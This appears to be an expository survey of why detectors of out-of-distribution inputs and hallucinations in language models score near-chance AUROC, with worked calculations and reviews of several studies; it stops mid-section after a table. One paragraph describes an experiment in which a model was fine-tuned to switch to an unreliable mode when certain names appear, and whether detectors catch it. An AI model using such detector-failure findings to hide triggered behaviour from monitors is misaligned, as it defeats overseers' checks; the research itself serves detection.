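# Near-Chance AUROC in Out-of-Distribution Studies of Language Models: Causes and Interpretation

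## What AUROC measures and what is being detected

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well a score separates two groups of cases. Perfect separation gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. The measure comes from signal detection theory, and medical researchers have long used it to judge diagnostic tests. Researchers who study large language models use it to judge detectors that flag, for example, wrong answers or inputs unlike anything in the model's training data.

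Many of these detectors do well on in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the data used to build the detector, but score near chance on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source. A score is near chance when it is so close to 0.5 that the evaluation can barely, if at all, distinguish the detector from guessing. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have no usable signal on the new data, the detector may depend on the wrong feature, the choice of test data may have determined the score in advance, or the test may have been too small and noisy to tell a weak detector from a useless one. Choosing among these explanations requires knowing what the 0.5 measures, and papers on language models use both AUROC and the phrase "OOD detection" for at least three different tasks.

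### Counting pairs

Call a case positive if the detector ought to flag it and negative if it ought not. Pair every positive with every negative and compare the two scores in each pair. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the scoring rule: a pair earns 1 if the positive case has the higher score, 1/2 if the scores tie, and 0 if the negative case has the higher score. The average over all pairs is the AUROC. Writing s⁺ and s⁻ for the scores of a randomly chosen positive and a randomly chosen negative,

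AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻).

Suppose a detector of wrong answers scores three wrong answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The wrong answers are the positives, and pairing each one with each right answer gives nine pairs.

| | Right answer, 0.7 | Right answer, 0.4 | Right answer, 0.2 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong answer, 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
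| Wrong answer, 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ |

The detector earns 6.5 points out of 9, so its AUROC is 0.72. Hanley and McNeil apply the same calculation to CT images from 109 patients, 51 with disease and 58 without. One reader rated the images on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", and the average score across the 2,958 pairs was 0.893.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of positives above a threshold against the share of negatives above it, as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. This area is the same number as before. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula that is easy to check by hand. AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. In the example, no right answers score above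 0.9, a third score above 0.6, and half score above 0.4 if the tie counts as half. The average of 0, 1/3 and 1/2 is 0.28, so AUROC is again 0.72.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the highest score from 0.9 to 900 would not affect it. Calculating it requires no assumptions about the shape of the two score distributions. This can be a problem in OOD work because the AUROC stays the same if every score rises by the same amount on new data, even though a threshold chosen on the old data may now flag everything.

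### What 0.5, 0.75 and 0.28 look like

With nine pairs, an AUROC of exactly 0.5 corresponds to 4.5 points. A detector that gives every case the same score reaches this total through nine ties, worth half a point each. If a detector's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUROC averages 0.5 across many tests, but may be well above or below that on any single small test.

An AUROC of 0.5 can also arise when positives receive both the highest and the lowest scores. For example, if the positives score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the negatives score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the total is again 4.5 points out of 9. But a detector that scored each case by its distance from 0.5 would earn 6.5 points on the same data. An AUROC of 0.5 therefore shows that higher scores do not go with positives overall, but the scores may still carry information.

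An AUROC of 0.75 means that the positive scores higher than the negative in three of every four positive-negative pairs. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an AUROC of 0.75 puts the group means a little under one standard deviation apart, so the two distributions overlap heavily. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates 0.9 and above as excellent, 0.7 to 0.8 as fair, and 0.5 to 0.6 as a fail.

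An AUROC below 0.5 means that the order is wrong more often than right. Negating all six scores in the worked example reduces the total to 2.5 points, an AUROC of 0.28. A detector that is reliably below 0.5 is called inverted. An inverted detector at 0.28 separates the groups exactly as well as one at 0.72, but a user must know to flip the order, and there is usually no way to know this on unfamiliar data without labels.

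### Why class balance does not matter

Wrong answers may make up 1% of one dataset and half of another, but this difference alone does not change the AUROC. Suppose the example had three hundred right answers instead of three, with each of their scores repeated a hundred times. There would be 900 pairs, the detector would get 650 points, and the AUROC would still be 0.72.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) checked this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They drew scores for three hypothetical classifiers from fixed distributions, in datasets of 10,000 cases with positives and negatives in ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed constant across the ratios, as did the chance level of 0.5. The main alternative measure, the area under the precision-recall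 curve, changed drastically with the ratio. (Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive.) The chance level for this area is the share of positives in the dataset, so no single value represents guessing in every dataset.

Older advice favored precision-recall over AUROC for imbalanced data. Hendrycks and Gimpel thought AUROC "not ideal" when the two classes differ greatly in frequency, and reported both measures. McDermott and colleagues reviewed the literature behind this advice and found that papers often gave it without a citation or credited it to works that do not argue for it. For comparing a detector with chance, the later papers have the better case, because the comparison needs a chance level that does not change with class frequency.

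AUROC is invariant to the class ratio only if the score distributions stay fixed. A benchmark that reaches a 1:99 ratio by adding easier negatives will have a higher AUROC, and a rare class makes the estimate noisier. AUROC also doesn't measure how many alarms would be false in practice. At the same point on the ROC curve, Richardson and colleagues' simulated classifier had a precision of 0.87 at a ratio of 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99.

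### Three tasks under one name

Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished between predicting whether a trained classifier has misclassified an example and predicting whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Work on language models has added a third problem, moving a trained detector from one labelled dataset to another, and the term "OOD detection" is now used loosely for all three.

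| Task | Positive case | Negative case | What 0.5 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones | An input from the new source | An input from the original source | Unfamiliar inputs do not tend to score higher than familiar ones |
| Catching wrong answers on unfamiliar data | A wrong answer | A right answer within the same new data | The model's errors do not tend to score higher than its successes |
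| Moving a trained detector to a new dataset | Whatever the detector's training labels marked as positive, such as a false statement | The remaining cases in the new dataset | The rule fitted on the old data does not order the new cases |

When the task is to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, the labels depend only on which dataset each input came from, not on how well the model answers. Papers differ on which class they count as positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD inputs as positives and uses scores that should rise with uncertainty. *How Good Are Large Language Models at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD inputs as negatives and uses scores that should rise with confidence. The two conventions give identical AUROCs, because swapping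 the classes and reversing the scores together does not change which pairs of inputs are ranked correctly. A reader who notices only one of these changes will mistake an AUROC of 0.3 for 0.7.

A score near 0.5 on this task can be harmless, because the classifier may handle the unfamiliar inputs well. Jelenić and colleagues trained two small language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences and used Yelp reviews as the unfamiliar inputs. A detector based on the classifier's top probability scored 0.54 with RoBERTa and 0.43 with ELECTRA. They suspected that the scores were low because the classifiers did better on Yelp than on the film reviews. Yelp reviews are longer and contain more cues, which would raise the classifiers' confidence.

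In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a general objection that covers this kind of case. They argue that uncertainty-based methods conflate high uncertainty with being OOD, and that methods based on the model's internal features conflate distance in feature space with being OOD. They regard the resulting errors as irreducible and report that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch. The Yelp result fits their point about uncertainty well, since a classifier can be certain about an unfamiliar input and be right.

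When the positives are wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.5 is harder to excuse, because the score gives a user no guidance about which answers to distrust. The labels in this case also depend on the model. Two models that answer the same thousand questions make different mistakes, so their detectors' AUROCs are computed on different sets of positives.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies the vocabulary and methods of OOD detection to a different task, error detection. It counts any incorrect response as a hallucination, treats the choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) as a classification problem, and uses two geometric scores from OOD research to find the errors. On 1,319 commonsense multiple-choice questions answered by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, these scores reached AUROCs of 0.66 and up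 to 0.69, against 0.63 for a simple confidence baseline. These AUROCs measure how well the scores separate incorrect answers from correct ones, not unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

When familiar and unfamiliar data are pooled, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers also reflects how well the score separates the two sources. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of familiar questions and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones wrong, the test has equally many of each, and a detector gives every unfamiliar question the same high score and every familiar question the same low score. Within each source all scores are tied, so the detector can't tell wrong answers from right ones and its AUROC is 0.5. On the pooled data its AUROC is 0.74, because five in six wrong answers come from the unfamiliar source, compared with only about one in three right answers.

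When a detector trained on one dataset is tested on another, its AUROC is a transfer score. A score of 0.5 means that the rule fitted on the old dataset ranks positives above negatives in the new one no better than chance. A different rule, fitted on labelled examples from the new dataset, might still succeed. Transfer scores can also fall well below 0.5 when the feature that went with positives in the old dataset goes with negatives in the new one. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues mention cost and sensitivity to distribution shift as known weaknesses of trained detectors.

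### The families of detectors

The cheapest detectors use the probabilities that the model computes anyway. For a classifier, the standard choice is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the most likely class; an alternative is the entropy, which is higher when the probability spreads more evenly over the options. The energy score works on the raw outputs before their conversion into probabilities, by taking the logarithm of their summed exponentials. For a generated answer of T tokens, a common choice is perplexity,

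PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ),

where x is the prompt and each term is the log-probability of a token given everything before it. Higher perplexity means lower confidence. All of these are uncertainty scores or, with the sign reversed, confidence scores.

Another family of methods samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. This requires no training, but it multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues add that it suits short factual answers better than multi-step reasoning, where several different paths can all be valid.

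Distance methods are internal-state detectors, meaning that they work from the model's activations (the lists of numbers inside the network) rather than from its text. They store the activations of familiar inputs and measure how far a new input lies from them. Cosine distance uses the angle to the nearest stored example. Mahalanobis distance fits a bell-shaped cloud around the mean μₖ of each familiar class, with a shared covariance matrix Σ, and takes the smallest value of

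(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

over the classes, where z is the new activation. Dividing by the covariance makes a step count for more in directions where familiar inputs hardly vary.

Mahalanobis distance failed in the one-shot setting tested by Liu, Zhan and colleagues, where the detector had only one familiar example per class to fit. It scored exactly 0.5 on all four of their test set-ups, while cosine distance on the same fine-tuned model scored between 0.91 and 0.99. The activations therefore held plenty of information, and the 0.5 came from how the detector calculates its scores. The likely reason is that one example per class leaves no spread from which to estimate Σ, so every input gets the same score and every pair ties.

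Bayesian fine-tuning produces a distribution over possible weights instead of a single set. The detector then measures how much the predictions vary across draws from that distribution. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less compute. Jelenić and colleagues ran each input through the network 30 times with random units switched off and took the entropy of the averaged prediction.

Probes are small classifiers, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations with labelled examples of what they want to detect. A linear probe scores an activation by how far it lies along one direction in activation space. Of these families, only probes need labels for the target itself, so most questions about transfer concern them.

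### How high scores became the expectation

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate such detectors. They trained a classifier on one public dataset, used a second as the unfamiliar data, and scored every input by its maximum softmax probability. They warned that this probability is misleading as a direct measure of confidence. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91 percent. Real digits still tended to score higher, and the AUROC for digits against noise was 0.90.

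Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 text results covered most of the range between chance and perfect detection. A sentiment classifier trained on amateur film reviews separated them from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. A topic classifier for newsgroup posts reached 0.75 when the unfamiliar posts came from newsgroups left out of its training. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* scored 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed to the weblogs' similarity in style to newswire. All of these scores differed from chance with high statistical significance, so even the weak 0.61 was not a chance result.

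Later, larger transformer models achieved higher AUROC, especially with distance methods on far shifts, where the new data come from a clearly different domain. Jelenić and colleagues trained RoBERTa and ELECTRA on eight text-classification datasets and used a general-purpose text corpus as the out-of-distribution data. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.98, higher than that of maximum softmax probability in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset.

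Liu, Zhan and colleagues then tested LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, at sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters and without fine-tuning. Both distance methods scored 0.99 or higher on far shifts at every size, and the team concluded that language models are "natural far-OOD detectors". The same methods scored between 0.89 and 0.98 on near shifts, where the unfamiliar inputs shared a topic with the familiar ones.

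The same experiments that produced the 0.99 also produced several scores near 0.5. With newsgroup posts as the familiar data, the energy score's AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.57 at all four model sizes, on the same shifts that distance in activation space detected almost perfectly. With film-review sentences as the familiar data, it fell to 0.37 for the smallest model. Liu, Zhan and colleagues attributed the poor results to the score's use of the model's output for the first token of each class name, because a model without fine-tuning often fails to produce class names at all. When they fine-tuned the smallest model on all the classification training examples, updating only a small set of added weights, the energy score's AUROC rose from 0.37 to 0.96 on the film reviews and from 0.57 to 0.97 on the newsgroups.

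## The view that the signal is missing

Fine-tuning fixed the energy score because LLaMA's activations already separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones and only the readout was faulty. Detectors of wrong answers often can't be fixed this way. Several research groups have built detectors that work on one set of answers but fall to an AUROC of about 0.5 on another, and some of these groups conclude that no feature of a model's internal state marks errors across tasks and datasets. On this view, a high in-distribution score comes from features that happen to accompany errors in one dataset, and the 0.5 on new data accurately reflects the lack of a general signal.

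The strong version of this view holds that the model's states carry no information about its errors on the new data. The weaker version holds that each kind of data has its own error signal and that no signal is common to all of them. A transfer AUROC near 0.5 is consistent with both versions, so distinguishing them requires fitting a detector on the new data.

### Five detectors on a new dataset

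*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. The paper studies hallucinations in answers that a model should base on a text in the prompt. The fitting data came from RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 responses by six language models in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. Its three tasks are answering everyday questions from short passages, summarizing news, and describing a business from structured data ("data-to-text"). The new data came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each model answered the questions, and a larger model, LLaMA-3 70B, judged the answers against reference answers.

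The team compared five internal-state detectors. ReDeEP, which they treat as the state of the art, combines measurements of how strongly the model's copying attention heads attend to the supplied text and how much the feed-forward layers change the model's internal representation. It treats weak attention and large changes as signs of hallucination. SAPLMA is an earlier classifier trained on hidden states. The other three are simpler. Two of them, logistic regression (a linear probe) and a random forest (a non-linear one), use activations at the last token. The third uses the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

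These are the AUROCs for answers by LLaMA-2 7B:

| Detector | Fitted and tested on RAGTruth | Fitted on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD | Fitted and tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 | not reported |

Fitting only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, the one most like SQuAD, did not help. The four trained detectors still scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on SQuAD. In the opposite direction, from SQuAD to RAGTruth, the three detectors tested scored between 0.45 and 0.50. With LLaMA-3 8B, logistic regression and the random forest scored 0.50 when transferred to SQuAD, and ReDeEP scored 0.59.

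Users tune ReDeEP's settings on each dataset, although it does not learn from labels the way a probe does. On Dolly, another set of answers based on supplied texts, it scored 0.62 for LLaMA-3 8B with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, the difference was smaller: ReDeEP scored 0.75 with settings tuned on RAGTruth and 0.72 with settings tuned on Dolly. What earns a high score on RAGTruth helps explain this asymmetry.

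### How pooling raised the starting point

LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 82 percent of its data-to-text test answers, compared with 35 percent of its answers to questions and 34 percent of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore built a naive classifier that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer faithful, regardless of content. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP.

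The 0.71 follows from the hallucination rates. If each task supplies the same number of answers, 54 percent of the hallucinated answers and 12 percent of the faithful ones are data-to-text. For a detector with only two outputs, AUROC is the average of the share of positives it flags and the share of negatives it does not flag, which here is (0.54 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.71.

ReDeEP's scores on the separate tasks are much lower than its pooled score. (For LLaMA-3 8B, the paper gives two values for the naive rule.)

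| Model | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summaries | Pooled | Naive rule, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.71 or 0.73 |

For every model, the pooled AUROC exceeds the AUROC on each of the three tasks. This can happen because the pooled AUROC also counts pairs of answers to different tasks. In the pooled LLaMA-2 7B test, only about 27 percent of the positive-negative pairs join two answers to the same task. ReDeEP's per-task scores imply that it scores 0.55 on these pairs and 0.80 on the pairs that cross tasks, where the naive rule, which uses only the task, scores 0.79. ReDeEP thus orders answers from different tasks about as well as the naive rule does, and within a task it is close to chance.

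A detector can easily identify the task. Data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe on LLaMA-2 7B's last-layer activations recognized these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0.

The drop on SQuAD is therefore smaller than it first appears. ReDeEP's 0.52 looks like the failure of a useful detector when compared with its pooled score of 0.73, but it is only slightly below the 0.55 it scores within tasks. Logistic regression has higher within-task scores, between 0.56 and 0.69 depending on the task and the experiment, but these are also far below its pooled 0.80. Pooling accounts for much of the apparent drop, but it doesn't explain why the transfer scores are so close to 0.5.

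Some of those transfer scores may understate how much signal the detectors retained. The sparse-autoencoder classifier's published precision and recall reproduce its published AUROC exactly if the team calculated the AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of graded scores. An AUROC calculated from yes-or-no decisions is 0.5 whenever a classifier flags everything, and the classifier fitted on SQuAD flagged every RAGTruth answer. Its graded scores might still have ranked the answers better than chance. SAPLMA, fitted on question answering, also flagged every data-to-text answer, but its AUROC there was 0.59, which is possible only with graded scores.

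### Signals that do not carry over

The detectors fitted on SQuAD itself are evidence against the strong claim. Logistic regression, the random forest and the sparse-autoencoder classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.69 there, and probes fitted on Dolly scored between 0.69 and 0.81 on Dolly. LLaMA-2 7B's activations therefore carry some information about its errors on SQuAD, which the rules fitted on RAGTruth did not capture. ReDeEP scored 0.52 on SQuAD even with settings tuned on SQuAD, so transfer does not explain its failure there.

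Dubanowska and colleagues say in their limitations section that their result is "not a definite statement on the impossibility of such methods". They allow that some detectors may work well above chance on particular pairs of datasets, or for a narrower definition of hallucination. They also doubt that hallucination is one well-defined phenomenon and recommend looking for specific kinds, such as a model's failure to recognize a person or thing in the question. A failed readout shows only that one way of extracting the information did not work. Other researchers have since recovered a signal by refitting probes after a failed transfer, which is the main evidence for the rival view that detectors read the wrong feature.

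This reply does not refute the weaker claim, which *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) defends directly. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1 percent of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are enough to predict its hallucinations on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether the same neurons predict errors in other domains. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of six domains (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code) and ran five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. To measure how much each neuron contributes to what the model computes next, they multiplied its activation by the length of its output weight vector. They then fitted a logistic regression classifier for each domain, with a penalty on each extra neuron so that only a small set remained, and tested each classifier on all six domains.

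The average AUROC was 0.78 within a domain and 0.56 across domains. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature and that each kind of knowledge involves its own neurons. The gap is large and appears in all five models, but the results don't fully support that conclusion. The 95 percent confidence interval for the cross-domain average runs from 0.545 to 0.581, which excludes chance, so a little of the signal carries over between domains. The average also includes many pairs that involve code, and even the classifiers fitted on code reached only 0.59 on it.

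The selected neurons are not very stable either. When Vaddi and Vaddi refitted a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, the two fits shared on average 47 percent of the neurons that either had selected. Each fit selected from at least 300,000 neurons using about a thousand examples, so many different small sets may predict equally well. Finding different neurons in different domains is therefore weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems.

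A near-chance score after transfer between models is even weaker evidence that the signal is missing. *CHORD* (2026) reports a pilot study with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, whose activation vectors happen to have the same length. Three trained detectors, including SAPLMA, did well on the model that supplied their training data and close to random on the other two. Training does not make the thousandth number in one model's activation vector mean the same as the thousandth number in another's. A linear rule moved from one model to another without translation would therefore score near 0.5 even if both models represented their errors perfectly.

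### Confident and repeated errors

Uncertainty scores usually involve no fitted rule, so they cannot fail because a rule fitted on one dataset does not transfer to another. They work only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. A model that has firmly learned a false association will give the wrong answer a high probability and repeat it when asked again. If most of its errors are like this, its uncertainty contains no signal of error, on familiar or unfamiliar data.

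In *MULTIHALUDET*, a study of hallucination detection in several languages, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) report scores that look like an example of a missing signal. On the English versions of two question-answering benchmarks, HaluEval and TriviaQA, they tested the average probability of the answer's tokens, the average entropy, and P(True), a method that prompts the model to say whether an answer is correct. With Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2 7B, all twelve AUROCs fell between 0.41 and 0.50. Alvi and colleagues attribute this to severe miscalibration, but miscalibration alone can't be the reason, because a model can be far too confident and still rank its answers well.

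The composition of the test set also limits what can be concluded from these scores. For TriviaQA, Alvi and colleagues paired each reference answer with a wrong answer written by Gemma-2-2B, so neither answer came from the model whose probabilities they measured. The low scores show that Mistral and LLaMA-2 do not assign especially low probability to Gemma's mistakes, but not that they are confident in their own. On the same data, every classifier trained on hidden states scored at least 0.79, so the activations contained something that separated the two sets of answers, either whether they were true or only who wrote them.

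EleutherAI found a similar contrast on a different task in experiments from about 2024. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer accurately when the prompt contained one group of names and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained another. They gave the detectors only easy examples of accurate answering, then tested whether the detectors could identify the unreliable mode on harder questions. A confidence score based on how far the model's answers shifted when the team rephrased the prompt had an average AUROC of 0.51, about chance, while Mahalanobis distance on the activations averaged 0.87. The activations therefore contained information that the confidence score did not capture.

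The most direct evidence about confident errors comes from *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026), which asked four models questions from three trivia datasets and sampled three answers to each question. A question counted as hallucinated if none of the three answers contained the correct one. If at least two of the three wrong answers matched, the paper calls the error a Ghost; otherwise, it calls it Flickering. One model said three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball (he plays football), which is a Ghost. When asked who composed *The Mission*, the same model gave three different wrong answers, which is Flickering.

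Disagreement between sampled answers separated Flickering errors from correct answers with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96, but for Ghost errors the AUROCs were between 0.34 and 0.55. Darshan and colleagues warn that this gap is partly circular because they used agreement both to define the groups and to score the answers. Ghost errors have high agreement by definition, often higher than correct answers, so some AUROCs fall below 0.5. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups fixed and scored the answers in other ways.

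| Signal | AUROC for Ghost errors | AUROC for Flickering errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the three short answers | 0.34–0.55 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Differences in wording between the full responses | 0.46–0.75 | 0.69–0.88 |
| Differences in meaning between the full responses | 0.53–0.81 | 0.63–0.89 |
| How a single response took shape | 0.60–0.79 | 0.64–0.89 |

The last signal is available only for the study's two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in a masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. It uses one response at a time, so it cannot depend on agreement between responses. Ghost errors were harder to detect in every comparison, but this signal still detected them better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79. This is a good reason not to treat an AUROC of 0.5 for a confidence score as proof that an error produces no detectable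 signal.

LLaDA's own confidence did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA it averaged 0.951 for correct answers and 0.950 for wrong ones, and its AUROC for finding errors was 0.50 on all three datasets.

The two kinds of error combine by a simple formula, because both face the same correct answers. If π is the share of errors that are Ghosts, then

AUROC = π × AUROC(Ghost) + (1 − π) × AUROC(Flickering).

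Suppose 60 percent of the errors are Ghosts, on which a detector has an AUROC of 0.5, and 40 percent are Flickering, on which it has an AUROC of 0.8. The overall AUROC is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. From the 0.62 alone, a reader might think the detector is slightly useful on every error, when it is fairly good on some and useless on most. The numbers for LLaDA on TriviaQA are more extreme. Ghosts make up 77.4 percent of its errors, and the AUROC is 0.506 on Ghosts and 0.963 on the rest, so the overall AUROC is 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.61.

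An overall AUROC can therefore fall on new data even when the detector handles each kind of error exactly as before. If the AUROC is 0.5 for Ghosts and 0.9 for Flickering errors, a rise in the Ghost share of errors from 20 to 90 percent lowers the overall AUROC from 0.82 to 0.54. Darshan and colleagues found that Ghosts made up between 59 and 77 percent of the errors of LLaDA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but only 16 to 30 percent of Dream's. The kind of error can differ between models even on the same question. Among 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, 181 were Ghosts for LLaDA and Flickering for Dream, and 17 were the reverse. The shares also depend on how one decides that two answers match. A stricter test of meaning lowered the Ghost share in every setting, though Flickering errors remained easier to detect.

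One of the study's side experiments counts against the view that no signal is general. A detector for LLaDA that combined agreement between answers, the course of the generation process and features of the question had an average AUROC of 0.79 when fitted and tested on the same dataset. It scored 0.75 when fitted on two of the datasets and tested on the third. That is well above the chance level of 0.5, although the shift was milder than the one from news summaries to Wikipedia passages, since all three datasets consist of short factual questions.

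### Why exact Bayesian inference need not help

Token probabilities and repeated sampling are crude measures of uncertainty, but a more principled measure may also fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A Bayesian neural network measures uncertainty by the disagreement among the weights that fit the training data. In practice, researchers can only approximate the distribution over those weights, but the approximation is not the only possible cause of failure. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) showed in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that even exact inference need not flag unfamiliar inputs.

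They give a thought experiment with only two hypotheses, the functions g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g and cover a limited region. Once h is ruled out, there is no other hypothesis to make the prediction uncertain, so the uncertainty is zero both inside and outside the region. A detector that used this uncertainty would give every input the same score, and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 even though the inference was flawless.

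Real networks can express far more than two functions, and D'Angelo and Henning next considered infinitely wide ones, for which exact calculation is possible. With a suitable prior, such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions depend on a function k(x, x′) that states how closely the outputs at two inputs should vary together. The variance of its prediction at a new input x\* is

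σ²(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − Σ βᵢ(x\*) k(x\*, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the weights βᵢ depend on the data. If k shrinks steadily with the distance between two inputs, the first term is the same everywhere and the second is large only near training data. The variance is then low in familiar regions and high elsewhere, as a detector needs. But the k that corresponds to a standard network with ReLU units, a very common design, lacks both properties. Its first term changes from input to input, and the function does not behave like a measure of distance. Nothing then ties the variance to how familiar an input is. Among images, D'Angelo and Henning found a familiar handwritten digit with much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing from another dataset. They chose these two images as extremes, so the example shows that the ranges overlap, not that the AUROC is 0.5.

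D'Angelo and Henning tested no language models, and they concluded only that exact inference may fail. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores outperformed the corresponding non-Bayesian scores on two image datasets with at most 5,000 training examples. *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* observes that Bayesian networks tend to do worse than other methods at OOD detection, but attributes this to a difference that researchers can remove, because the other methods see examples of unfamiliar data during training and the Bayesian networks had not.

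D'Angelo and Henning also argue that improving a model's predictions can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They fitted data that followed a repeating pattern, using two different priors. A general-purpose prior made the model uncertain wherever it had no data, which helps detection. A prior that assumed a repeating pattern cut the error on held-out data from 0.029 to 0.014, but the model then confidently continued the pattern far beyond the data, so its uncertainty no longer marked unfamiliar inputs. Something similar may have happened with the sentiment classifiers that Jelenić and colleagues tried on Yelp reviews, which handled the inputs well but had detection scores near 0.5.

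## The view that the detector reads the wrong feature

A detector can score near chance on new data even when the model's activations separate the new positives from the new negatives. For example, the linear probe that Dubanowska and colleagues fitted on RAGTruth failed on SQuAD, but one fitted on SQuAD itself did not. The first probe may have learned a feature that accompanied hallucinations in RAGTruth but has little to do with them in SQuAD. If so, different training data might produce a detector that works on both datasets, though no training data would help if the two share no signal.

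Suppose a detector reads some yes-or-no feature perfectly and ignores everything else. Its AUROC is then the average of the share of positives that have the feature and the share of negatives that lack it. If both shares are 95 percent in the training data, the AUROC there is 0.95. On new data where half of each group has the feature, the AUROC is 0.5. On new data where 20 percent of the positives and 80 percent of the negatives have it, the AUROC is 0.2. The detector does the same thing each time, and only the link between feature and label changes. A detector with no signal would average 0.5, so a score reliably below 0.5 is evidence for this view in particular.

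### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann gave an early demonstration in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt SAPLMA, the hidden-state classifier, for Meta's LLaMA 30B, training a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations at the end of each statement. Their data were short statements about seven subjects, including animals, cities and companies, and roughly half were true. They trained the network on six subjects and tested it on the seventh, then on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They measured accuracy, the share of statements classified correctly, at three layers of the model.

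| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements, with no negations in training | Negated statements, after adding the originals and another subject's negations to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.57–0.63 |

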